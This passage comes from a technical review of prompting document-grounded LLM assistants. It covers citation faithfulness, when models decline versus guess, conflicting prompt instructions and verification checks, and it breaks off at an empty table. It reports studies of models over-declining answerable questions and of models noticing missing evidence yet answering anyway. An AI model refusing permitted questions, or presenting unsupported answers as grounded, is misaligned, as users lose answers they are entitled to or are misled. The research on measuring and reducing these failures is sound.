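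The decision to cite is spread across several parts of the model. An early layer seems to mark a name that appears in both the document and the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. Many components in the middle layers add to this signal, and later layers turn it into a citation. Disrupting one middle-layer component reduced citations by more than 60%, but restoring any single component rarely brought them back.

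The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences on the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a shallow matching process, running in parallel with the writing of the answer, may determine whether the model cites. But they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. Afendulev and colleagues' experiments give some evidence against this separation, because the sources their models reported depended on information stored while answering.

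The researchers also tried to correct citation errors by strengthening or weakening the components they had found. Multiplying the outputs of the components that promote citing by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations. Multiplying the outputs of the components that citing depends on by 0.6 removed nine of 13 spurious citations, with a small loss of accuracy. On the full set of questions, strengthening the components produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones.

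The method transferred poorly to HotpotQA, where an answer may need several documents. The share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to only 2.4%. These adjustments also change only whether a citation appears, so a citation induced this way is no better evidence that the document produced the answer.

### Whether citation use matters

If citations exist so that readers can check claims, the cited passage only needs to support the claim. An employee who opens Passage A and finds 25 days has confirmed the answer, however the model arrived at it. Abbas and colleagues therefore seem wrong to argue that a passage has no "confirmatory power" if it didn't produce the claim. If the model would have given the same answer without the passage, its answer even adds a little independent evidence, as Zhou, Sang and colleagues say of user suggestions.

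Whether a model uses the source it cites matters more when documents change. Suppose the company raises its allowance to 28 days and updates Passage A. A model that had been answering from memory would still answer 25, and might still cite Passage A. An audit of citation support before the update would have missed the problem, because Passage A supported the answer then. Employees who open the passage will see the error, but many won't open it.

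Whether the model used the document it cites can also matter to a careful reader when documents disagree. Suppose the search returns last year's handbook, with 25 days, and this year's, with 28. A model that answers 25 and then chooses a citation to fit will cite the old handbook. The employee checks the citation, finds the figure and is reassured. Wallat and colleagues add that legal and medical documents can be too complex for a simple check, so their readers depend more on the model having used them properly.

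Flagging suspect citations in a live product is not yet practical. Suppose that missing a claim from memory costs c times as much as wrongly flagging a sound one. If a share p of the flags are correct, flagging is worthwhile only when

pc > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + c)

When both errors are equally harmful, flagging does more good than harm only if more than half of the flags are correct. For the best detector that Abbas and colleagues tested, 45% were. Before launch, a developer can still run the substitution test on the facts most likely to change.

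### Asking for quotations before the answer

Anthropic recommends that for documents over 20,000 tokens, developers have Claude extract word-for-word quotations first and then base its analysis only on those. This could make the answer depend more on the sources, because the model predicts the answer from text that now includes the quotations. But it doesn't force the model to use them. The model could also choose quotations that fit an answer it was already likely to give, which would still be post-rationalisation even though the quotations come first.

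*Training With "Paraphrasing the Original Text" Teaches LLM to Better Retrieve* (2023) reports the best-known result, in which Anthropic raised Claude 2.1's accuracy on long documents from 27% to 98% by adding the line "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context". This shows how much a prompt could help one model find a fact, but the result is old, and newer models may have less to gain.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, had models recite the relevant text, then answer from a new prompt containing only that text and the question. GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of long-document questions rose by up to four points. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7% on mathematics problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of irrelevant essays. Du and colleagues attribute the improvement to the shorter prompt, so the improvement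 may not carry over when the model quotes and answers in the same prompt.

The same experiments show that a model can quote a text accurately and still use it poorly. With prompts padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite the evidence exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Before You Speak*, tested a shopping assistant at Amazon and found that a prompt asking for citations raised the share of supported claims from 83.86% to 95.46%. Despite the title, they did not compare citing before the answer with citing after it. They also measured only whether sources supported the claims, not whether the assistant used those sources to produce them.

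Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, come closer to testing whether a model uses its sources. They built answers largely from copied sentences, then trained models to prefer such answers. On questions whose passages contradicted real-world facts, their version of Llama 3 8B followed the passage 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the next best method, *Context-DPO*. This suggests that learning to copy can make a model rely more on its sources. But the quotations make up the answer instead of coming before it, and the result depends on training, which a prompt can't supply.

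Quotations can also be inaccurate. An older Anthropic guide, *Minimizing hallucinations*, warns that Claude is more likely to invent quotations when documents are shorter than about 300 words, which would include the two handbook passages. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a program that forces the model to copy from the source, making 98.1% to 100% of quotations exact. Even then, the model may not use the quotation in its answer.

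The direct test would be to change a fact in the documents and compare a prompt that asks for quotations first with an ordinary one. None of these experiments did that. Even if quoting first doesn't make the model use the documents more, it can make some failures easier to see. If the model quotes "Staff get 28 days of leave a year" and then tells the employee they get 25, the contradiction is visible in the answer.

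## "Say when the sources do not answer": declining too rarely and too often

A model told to decline when the sources don't contain the answer may still answer, or it may decline when they do contain it (*over-declining*). Most tested models answer too readily. A firmly worded instruction makes them decline much more often when they should, but it usually also makes them decline a few questions they would have answered correctly.

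### When sources are sufficient

Sources are *sufficient* if a reader could answer the question from them without adding facts from elsewhere. The table shows four ways a staff handbook can be insufficient.

| Problem | Question | What the passages contain | A good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Can I sell unused leave? | Nothing about selling leave | Say that the passages don't mention it |
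| Partial | How many days can I carry over? | Carrying over needs a manager's approval | Give the rule and say that no limit is stated |
| Contradictory | How many days do I get? | 25 in one undated passage, 28 in another | Give both figures and point out the conflict |
| Wrong scope | How many days do I get as a part-timer? | 25 days for full-time staff | Say that the figure covers only full-time staff |

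"The sources do not say" is a different answer from "no". A source's silence supports a "no" only when the source claims to be complete, for example by stating that staff may use unused leave only in the ways it lists.

A model can also claim too much about the documents. It sees only the passages that the search returned, so "the handbook sets no limit" may be false even if neither passage gives one. "The passages I found don't give a limit" is accurate either way, and it suggests to the employee that the full handbook may be worth checking. A good reply to the question about leave and carry-over might read:

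> You get 25 days of leave a year [A]. You can carry over unused leave with a manager's approval [B]. I found no passage on how many days you can carry over, but you could check the full handbook or ask your manager.

A model that replied only "The information is not available" would leave out two facts the employee asked for. Most of the experiments below can't detect this omission, because they use questions with a single answer and count each reply as either an answer or a decline.

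### Passages about the wrong year, person or place

Wang and colleagues designed MisleadQA, published in October 2026, to test passages that are true but have the wrong scope. It contains 959 multiple-choice questions, such as what California's minimum wage was on 1 January 2015. One of the five options is always "Insufficient information". Each question comes with three short passages:

- The right passage gives the correct figure.
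- The out-of-scope passage gives a true figure for something else, such as the minimum wage on 1 January 2016.
- The false passage presents the 2016 figure as the one for 2015.

The out-of-scope and false passages therefore point to the same wrong option, and a model that picks it has been misled. Six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered the questions under two prompts, one ordinary and one strict. The ordinary prompt didn't say how to use the passages. The strict prompt told the models to rely only on passages that matched the question exactly in subject, time, population and conditions. It also told them not to correct the evidence from outside knowledge, and to decline if the evidence was insufficient or contained unresolved conflicts.

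The table shows average results, with the ordinary prompt first and the strict prompt second. The first row covers all 959 questions. The other rows cover only the questions that a model had answered correctly without any passages, roughly half.

| Passages supplied | Correct | Misled | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 98.7% → 91.3% | 0.6% → 3.1% | 0.2% → 0.8% |
| Out of scope | 56.8% → 7.0% | 29.3% → 15.1% | 12.2% → 77.9% |
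| False | 17.9% → 13.9% | 75.4% → 69.4% | 6.4% → 13.2% |
| Right and out of scope | 98.8% → 93.8% | 0.9% → 1.9% | 0.0% → 2.0% |
| Right and false | 77.1% → 42.3% | 21.0% → 12.6% | 1.7% → 44.5% |

When the models were given only an out-of-scope passage, the strict prompt halved the misled answers and made the models decline most of the time, as a document assistant should. It also removed nearly all the correct answers, which the models must have produced from their own knowledge. This loss matters less for a handbook assistant than for a general one, and the test exaggerates it by counting only questions the models could already answer.

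When the models received only the right passage, the strict prompt lowered correct answers by seven points. Over-declining explains less than one of those points, and the rest came from models choosing wrong options. Most of the loss came from Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, which got 78% and 81% right with the strict prompt, while the other four models stayed at 93% or above. The reason is unclear. The strict prompt contains several clauses, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the extra wrong answers or which caused the extra declining.

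Models also differed widely when the right and false passages appeared together. The strict prompt called for declining in that case, which Gemma 3 12B did 99% of the time and Qwen3 32B only 7%. With the ordinary prompt, the models were misled 38% of the time when the false passage came first and 4% when the right one did. The passages followed the question in the prompt, so the first passage was also the closest to the question.

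For 200 of the questions, Wang and colleagues separately asked the models whether each passage applied. The models identified only 62% of the out-of-scope passages, although each one stated its date, place or subject. Even after classifying a passage as inapplicable, they gave the wrong answer that the passage supported 20% of the time on questions they could answer without passages. They had to reply with a single letter and couldn't reason first, which may have made this worse.

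### How often models answer without enough evidence

Zhang and colleagues measure both kinds of error on the same question by pairing it with two passages, one sufficient to answer it and one not. One question is when Massachusetts first required children to attend school. The sufficient passage mentions that compulsory education began in Massachusetts in 1852, and the insufficient one is identical except that it omits the state and the year. The prompt limited the models to the passage and, for cases where it was insufficient, included the instruction "do not guess" and the reply to give, "I don't know".

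Despite this instruction, 35 of the 39 models answered when the passage lacked the evidence more often than they declined when the passage contained it. (A model with and without its thinking mode counts as two.) Gemma 4 31B, one of the better models, answered 23% of the questions without evidence and declined 7% of those with it. OLMo 3 7B had the opposite problem, answering 12% of the questions without evidence and declining 48% of those with it. The newest models in the test date from April 2026.

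A missing page is easier to notice than a contradiction, because a contradictory document still contains something that looks like an answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered long documents containing text, tables and images so that they no longer answered a question. Given a severe declining instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 86% of the time when the evidence was missing and 71% when it was corrupted, for instance by changed numbers. It declined 65% of the time when the question asked about a period the document did not cover, but only 38% when a new caption contradicted the document.

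Developers can train a model to decline, but Zhang and colleagues show that this can easily go wrong. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on answerable questions that required several facts and unanswerable questions that required only one. The model learned to tell the two types of question apart instead of checking the passage. It declined 62% of the single-fact questions it could have answered and answered 63% of the several-fact questions it should have declined. When the researchers swapped the types in training, the errors swapped too. Training on sufficient and insufficient passages for the same questions brought all these error rates below 20%.

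### Whether adding passages makes models decline less

Joren and colleagues' finding suggests that giving a model passages with too little information can make it more likely to answer than giving it none. Passages on unrelated subjects can have the opposite effect, since Fasolino's model declined every time it received them.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without a Wikipedia search tool. Half of their 1,188 questions had no definite answer that a search could find. Some were about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rested on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or were ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

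With search, the models correctly answered 68.8% of the answerable questions, up from 55.5%, but correctly declined only 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi K2 improved slightly, so the harm is smaller than the overall average suggests.

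The content of the passages mattered much more than their presence. For the unanswerable questions, Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models declined only 16% to 20% of the time when all the documents seemed to support an answer, but 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated there was none. Only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated there was no answer, because people seldom write down what isn't known.

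An organisation that controls its own documents can partly correct this. If the handbook stated "There is no fixed limit on carrying leave over; your manager decides", the model could cite that sentence instead of having to detect that the answer is missing. The search still has to find it. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents of this kind for each question, declining improved by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search ranked them too low.

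Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect whether a model declines. GPT-4o mini was less likely to decline an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, but not after a series of unanswerable ones. An assistant that has just answered eight questions about leave may be more likely to invent an answer to a ninth that its sources don't cover. A test that asks each question in a fresh conversation would miss this effect.

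### Whether reasoning helps

One might expect a model that reasons at length to notice that evidence is missing. In most of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, switching on the model's thinking mode made it more likely to answer anyway:

| Model | Answered without evidence: thinking off | Thinking on | Declined with evidence: thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 18.4% | 41.2% | 26.6% | 6.2% |
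| Qwen3 32B | 33.8% | 56.4% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32.1% | 17.3% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.4% | 53.5% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27.9% | 56.6% | 6.4% | 2.1% |

Thinking reduced over-declining in four of these five models, so it seems to have made them more likely to answer in general. For Qwen3 8B this was arguably a fair trade-off, but Qwen3.6 27B gained four points when the passage was sufficient and lost 29 when it was not. Qwen3.5 9B is a clear exception, which shows that longer reasoning doesn't always have this effect. The prompt asked every model to reason step by step when the passage was sufficient, so the models did some reasoning even with thinking off.

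*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a larger but older benchmark, supports the same conclusion. It combines 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 that a model should not answer outright. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. Two of the 20 models tested were reasoning versions of other models in the test. The reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B declined 46% of the time when it should have, compared with 66% for the original. For Qwen2.5 32B, the figures were 43% and 71%. Both reasoning versions gave more correct answers than the originals to questions that could be answered.

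Model size made little difference in that benchmark. Llama 3.1 declined correctly 66% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed the Tulu 3 models through training and found that the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, made them decline less. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar cause for their results, since such training often treats a justified "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

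Reasoning models sometimes seem to notice that information is missing and answer anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five small reasoning models mathematics problems with missing or faulty information. The prompt told the models to make no additional assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked sufficient information. The models did so for only 17% to 54% of the faulty problems. Given a problem that used an undefined operation, one model wrote that the problem might lack sufficient information, then kept trying to guess what the operation was until it reached its length limit.

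When the researchers interrupted such endless attempts and asked for an immediate answer, the models could decline in more than half of them. A simple program that read the models' internal states could also tell faulty problems from sound ones, usually more than 80% of the time by the end of the reasoning. The researchers then used these states to encourage declining during the reasoning. This raised the rate of declining to between 61% and 78% and lowered accuracy on sound problems by at most 2.5 points.

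The claim that models "err knowingly" is a little too strong. For part of the evidence, Liu and colleagues asked the models to explain why a problem was unanswerable, a request that presupposes it is. The results do show that the information needed to decline is often present before the model answers. Developers who cannot access a model's internal states need a remedy in the prompt or in a check outside the model.

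Telling a model what to reason about can work better than a general request to reason. In the document tests by Madhusudhan and colleagues, asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think step by step barely changed how often it declined. Asking it to reason about whether the evidence was available before committing to an answer raised correct declining from 17% to 83%. But correct answers to answerable questions fell from 67% to 46%, a large loss for most applications.

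### When an answer is worth the risk

Whether a model should answer or decline depends on how sure it is and how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

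With a threshold of t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At 80%, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. A developer can choose t by deciding how many correct answers they would give up to avoid one wrong answer; t = 0.75 corresponds to three.

Ordinary tests give no points for either a wrong answer or a decline, which is the same as setting t to zero. The model that is 60% sure would then score 0.6 on average by answering and zero by declining. Even at 5% sure, it would score better on average by answering. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a major reason why models guess, since developers train and choose models to do well on such tests. They propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each test question.

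Models from different makers vary widely in how often they guess instead of declining. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis looked at the questions each model failed to answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra had guessed on 59% of them and Gemini 4 Argon on 4%. The questions were closed-book, so these rates describe the models' default behavior and may not predict how they respond when the prompt includes sources and an instruction to decline if the sources do not answer.

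The rule also gives a way to judge a prompt. When the model had only an out-of-scope passage, the strict prompt in MisleadQA led to about 50 fewer correct answers and about 16 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. That is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3.1 points, which corresponds to t above 0.76. When the model had only the right passage, the strict prompt led to fewer correct answers and more wrong ones, so no threshold could justify it.

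For a document assistant, p has to be the probability that the sources support the answer. A model may be 95% sure from its training that most employers limit carry-over to five days. If it compared that figure with the threshold, it would give an ungrounded answer while still following the instruction.

### Whether models can follow a stated threshold

The instruction "Answer only if you are more than 75% sure" works only if the model can estimate its own confidence. None of these experiments put such a threshold in the prompt and checked whether the models kept to it. The closest was by Madhusudhan and colleagues, who had models rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and counted any answer rated 3 or lower as a decline.

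On documents, requiring a rating raised GPT-5's rate of correct declining from 2.0% to 58.6%, while correct answers to answerable questions fell only from 62.9% to 61.7%. GPT-5 could often detect that the document didn't contain the answer, but it answered anyway unless it had to give a rating. The rate of correct declining rose from 17.0% to 52.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 3.6% to 13.6% for Qwen2.5-VL 32B, a smaller open model.

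The ratings didn't mean the same thing for every kind of question. The best cut-off for Claude was 4 on questions about documents but 1 on questions about scientific images, where Claude gave high ratings whether or not the question had an answer. The researchers also picked the cut-offs using the test questions, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would be on new questions.

A stated threshold of 75% probably has no fixed meaning for a model either. A developer can find out which ratings meet it by collecting ratings on a sample of real questions and calculating what share of the answers at each rating the sources support. If 90% of the answers rated 5 are supported but only 60% of those rated 4 are, an application with a threshold of 75% should show only the answers rated 5. A program can then apply the cut-off instead of the model.

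### Mild and severe wordings

The wording of the declining instruction can make a very large difference. Madhusudhan and colleagues compared a mild version, which left the models free to decline without pressing them, with a severe one that spelled out consequences for wrong answers. These are the results on documents:

| Model | Correct answers: mild | Severe | Correctly declined: mild | Severe |
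|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3% | 64.6% | 17.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | 61.2% | 2.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 58.2% | 59.8% | 3.6% | 37.9% |

With the severe wording, the models correctly declined far more often and lost few or no correct answers. Claude still answered more than a quarter of the questions it should have declined, and GPT-5 answered nearly half. On the scientific images, GPT-5's rate of correct declining rose from 4.9% to 37.2%, but its rate of correct answers fell by 6.5 points.

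Gentler changes had smaller effects in the search experiments by Xie and colleagues. Telling six models to treat declining as a valid response raised correct declining from 50.2% to 60.2% on average. Adding examples of appropriate declining raised it to 63.4%, and having the model first judge whether the question was answerable raised it to 61.5%. Each method reduced correct answers by less than two percentage points on average, but some drops were larger, such as from 71.3% to 65.8% for Llama 3.3 70B with the first method.

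Kirichenko and colleagues tried a longer system prompt that described when to decline. It told the models to question false assumptions, ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. Both ordinary and reasoning models declined more often, and the share of declines that were justified hardly changed.

Kirichenko and colleagues also report that models rarely over-declined, whereas Adlakha and colleagues found high rates of over-declining for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. These findings can both be true because Kirichenko and colleagues measured the share of all declines that were justified, while Adlakha and colleagues measured how many answerable questions the models declined. If a test contains many unanswerable questions, most declines can be justified even though the model declines a fair number of answerable ones. *AbstentionBench*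 also counts a partial answer, or one with suitable caveats, as declining, so much of what it measures is closer to the good staff-leave reply than to a bare "I don't know".

Benchmarks can make a severe instruction look more useful than it would be in practice, because they contain so many unanswerable questions. In the document tests by Madhusudhan and colleagues, where 45% of the questions were unanswerable, the severe wording would prevent about 245 unsupported answers from Claude per thousand questions and lose about 15 correct ones. If an application's search worked well and only 5% of questions lacked an answer in the sources, the same wording would prevent about 27 unsupported answers and lose about 26 correct ones. The estimates of lost correct answers are uncertain, because the drop in Claude's correct answers was small enough to be due to chance. But the calculation suggests that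 a developer should find out how often the search fails before choosing the wording.

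## Combining the instructions and checking the result

Developers usually put all four instructions into one prompt, along with others about tone, length and helpfulness. Some of these can conflict, and then the model can't fully follow them all. Software checks can catch some of the resulting errors, and training can change which instructions the model follows in a conflict.

### Where the instructions conflict

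Most developers also want an assistant to be helpful and complete, which can conflict with the declining instruction. When an employee asks how many days they can carry over, a complete answer needs a number, but the declining instruction requires the model to say that the passages don't give one. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 includes sample wording against settling for a partial solution, which would make this conflict worse. OpenAI wrote that wording for agents that carry out tasks and may stop too early, whereas a partial answer is often right for a handbook assistant.

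Giving the model a role can have a similar effect. Google warns that Gemini 3 sometimes ignores other instructions in order to stay in an assigned character. An expert on the company's leave policy would know the carry-over limit, so a model playing that expert may be more likely to state one.

The instruction "Cite after each claim" conflicts with admitting that no source exists. "I found no passage on how many days you can carry over" is a claim, but no passage supports it. The model can break the rule by leaving out the citation, cite a passage that doesn't support the sentence, or drop the sentence. A developer can avoid this by exempting such statements from the citation instruction.

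A strict ban on outside knowledge also stops the model from pointing out an obvious misprint, such as 250 days of leave a year. Another of OpenAI's samples for GPT-6 forbids "unsolicited warnings, disclaimers" about hypothetical risks, and a developer who copied it might accidentally suppress that kind of comment too.

Asking for a short answer can lead the model to leave out conditions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that "Be concise" can make responses too short, and recommends listing what a short answer must keep, including "any material caveat". In the leave example, that caveat is the manager's approval.

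Models vary in how they handle conflicting instructions. According to OpenAI, unclear or conflicting guidance can make GPT-6 Astra pause and stop work early, so developers should state which instructions take priority. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes requests in which Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, received both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but it had to think more carefully first.

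### Why most studies can't credit a single instruction

Most of the experiments in earlier sections, including MisleadQA, changed several instructions at once, so they can't show which instruction caused a result or whether one did harm that the others hid. Researchers have a fair reason to test instructions together, since they often want to know whether a realistic prompt works.

To separate the effects, researchers could switch each of the four instructions on or off independently. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 prompts, and each model would answer the same questions with all of them. Then

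effect of an instruction = average score of the 8 prompts with it − average score of the 8 prompts without it

With 500 questions, this takes 8,000 answers per model. The design also shows how the instructions affect each other. These invented figures give the number of unsupported additions per hundred answers:

| | Without the outside-knowledge ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Without the source restriction | 30 | 10 |
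| With the source restriction | 8 | 7 |

The restriction prevents 22 additions when used alone but only three when the ban is also present, because the two instructions prevent mostly the same additions. A developer who started with both and deleted the ban would see one more addition and might conclude that the ban was useless. Deleting only the restriction would add three, but deleting both would add 23.

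Researchers could run eight well-chosen prompts instead of 16, but the usual way of choosing them makes some of these joint effects impossible to tell apart. The experiment should also use several wordings of each instruction. Madhusudhan and colleagues' mild and severe instructions to decline had such different effects that researchers could infer little about one from a test of the other.

### Prompt length and absolute rules

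In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers to keep words such as "always", "never", "must" and "only" for things that should hold without exception, such as safety rules and required output fields. For matters of judgement, such as when to search again, it prefers rules that state the conditions. It gives no figures to support this advice.

The guide to GPT-5.6 adds "State each instruction once" and gives figures. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut costs by 33% to 67%. These tests used coding agents, which write and edit software, and OpenAI calls the results directional. Developers can make a prompt leaner by removing repeated instructions, removing examples or simplifying tool descriptions, but OpenAI reports only the combined effect of these changes. It also doesn't report how often the models added unsupported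 claims or declined.

OpenAI observed that repeating instructions such as "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe actions it was expected to take. Repeated warnings not to guess might similarly make document assistants decline too often, though OpenAI didn't test this.

Anthropic's evidence has similar limits. The company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models "with no measurable loss" on its coding tests, but it moved part of that text, such as the guidance on code review, into separate files that Claude loads when needed. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that one short instruction about brevity works as well as a list of every habit to avoid, and that instructions written for older models can make the output worse.

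Anthropic currently advises explaining the reason for a rule and saying what the model should do rather than what it shouldn't. This advice also covers Claude Fable 5.2. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic recommends replacing the older wording "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when" with "Use this tool when", because the stronger wording might make these models use the tool too often. Google's advice on these points is for Gemini 3.

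The most direct evidence still favors a severe declining instruction over a softer one. Madhusudhan and colleagues' severe wording made Claude Sonnet 4.5 decline correctly far more often, with little loss of correct answers. Anthropic also keeps firm rules where a mistake could injure someone. For applications that might receive questions about children's medicine, it publishes instructions under which Claude gives a dose only from the product's label and otherwise refers the person to a pharmacist or doctor. One version forbids "any amount, dose, dosing table, or typical range" without the label, including numbers that Claude remembers or calculates from the child's weight. A similar rule for staff leave would exclude both "five days" and "many employers allow five days".

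The same version includes an instruction to give adults the standard dose as usual, presumably so that the rule doesn't make Claude decline too often elsewhere. Anthropic words the block differently for different models and tells developers to use the version for their model exactly as written. This suggests that wording tuned for one model may not suit another, though Anthropic gives no test results for the block.

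### An instruction compared with a rule-based gate

In spring 2026, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* compared an instruction to decline with a *gate*, a program that blocks an answer if it appears to lack support. The gate calculates

support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

where A is how far three separate answers to the question agree, P is how similar the answer stays when the question is rephrased, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the sources. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the gate blocks any answer whose deficit is above 0.55.

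The test had ten questions of each of five types: answerable questions, unanswerable questions, questions that two sources answered differently, questions accompanied by related text that lacked the answer, and unanswerable questions with a demand for a confident reply. Each model was supposed to answer only the answerable questions and decline the rest. The table shows how often each model answered when it should have declined.

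| Model | Neither | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The instruction worked much better than the gate. With the instruction, though, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate declined none. That 10% rate is very uncertain, because one question in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

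The paper recommends combining the two, but these results give little reason to. Adding the gate to the instruction made no difference for the GPT-4o models and prevented one bad answer in 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a second test, of 100 questions with no sources, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 38 despite the instruction. The gate blocked all 38, but a program that declined whenever the search returned nothing would do the same without scoring.

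The gate's main weakness is that it measures consistency more than support. When two sources disagreed, both GPT-4o models passed the gate on seven of the ten questions by picking one source's answer and repeating it. A blended answer could pass just as easily. In "You can carry over up to five days with a manager's approval", the only main word missing from the handbook passages is "five", so C would be about 0.8. If the model said "five" every time, A and P would be about 1, giving a deficit of 1 − 2.8/3 = 0.07, far below the threshold.

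Anthropic suggests a simpler version of the same idea, running a prompt several times and treating inconsistencies as possible hallucinations. This check would miss the five days for the same reason.

All three models are from OpenAI and date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may follow the instruction better, which would make the gate even less necessary, but the study can't show that.

### Checks that don't rely on obedience

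The simplest reliable check is the arrangement OpenAI recommends for citations, in which the model writes only a label and the application looks up the text. If the model invents a label, the lookup fails, and the reader always sees real text. The check doesn't establish whether that text supports the sentence citing it.

If the model writes out quotations itself, a program can search for each one in the cited passage, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. This catches invented quotations but not quotations that mislead by leaving something out. For example, "Staff may carry over unused leave" matches Passage B word for word but omits the manager's approval.

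A program can also check that every number in the answer appears in the cited passage or the question. "Up to five days [B]" fails because "five" is in neither. "You have three days left" also fails, unless the model shows the calculation 25 − 22 = 3, which the program can verify. This check covers only numbers, but in a leave policy, wrong numbers are the errors most likely to harm an employee.

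A second model can judge whether the cited passage supports each claim. It should see only the claim and the passage, so that the rest of the answer doesn't influence its judgement. Anthropic says that in long agent tasks, separate checkers with a fresh context tend to do better than a model criticising its own work. Asking the model to check itself is cheaper, and Anthropic says it catches errors reliably, especially in coding and mathematics. But Anthropic tells developers to remove such requests for Claude Opus 5, which checks its work without being asked and may check too much if asked.

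Judges miss many errors, as the FACTS results showed, and their false alarms can outnumber the errors they catch. Suppose that eight answers in a hundred contain an unsupported claim, and that the judge catches half of these but also flags 10% of the sound answers. It then flags about 13 answers, only four of which contain an unsupported claim. If the application withholds every flagged answer, it loses nine good answers to stop four bad ones. It would lose fewer good answers by sending flagged ones back for another search or a rewrite.

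The last check, made before the model answers, is whether the sources are sufficient. Google recommends a prompt that has the model first verify that it has the information, and otherwise "state 'No Info' and STOP". This still depends on the model following the instruction, because the same model does both steps in one reply. FutureBench showed that asking a model to check passages can lead it to reject true ones.

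An application can enforce more by splitting the work into two calls. In the first, the model splits the question into parts and returns, for each part, either a quotation that answers it or the word "missing". A program checks the quotations. The second call asks only about the parts with a valid quotation, and the application itself adds "I found no passage on how many days you can carry over." The model writing the answer never receives the carry-over question, so it is less likely to invent an answer to it. The extra call makes the response slower, and a wrong "missing" in the first call makes the application decline a part it could have answered.

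OpenAI recommends searching again when a required fact is missing, and this search should come before declining. Anthropic warns that telling Claude Fable 5 to write out its internal reasoning can trigger a refusal, so the first call should ask only for quotations and verdicts.

None of these checks would catch an accurate quotation from last year's handbook. To prevent that, the application needs a date and a staff group on every document, so that a program can remove those that are outdated or meant for other staff before the model sees them.

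### Training the model instead

Training can make a model follow its sources, or decline, with less help from the prompt. Of the methods described earlier, *Context-DPO* and Long and colleagues' copying method made models follow passages more closely, and Zhang and colleagues' paired passages taught a model when to decline. Training for one of these aims may undermine the other, because *Context-DPO* rewards answering from whatever passage the prompt contains, while training to decline rewards rejecting some passages. A model trained only on the first kind of example gets no practice recognising irrelevant passages, so the training data should include both kinds.

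Training also requires access to the model's parameters, or a maker that offers training as a service, and the developer has to repeat it for each new model, whereas changing a prompt takes minutes. Training therefore makes most sense for an organisation that runs its own small model, since small models often follow these instructions less well.

### A prompt for the staff-leave assistant

The prompt below combines the four instructions and tries to avoid the conflicts described above. Each line has a reason next to it.

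| Line of the prompt | Reason |
|---|---|
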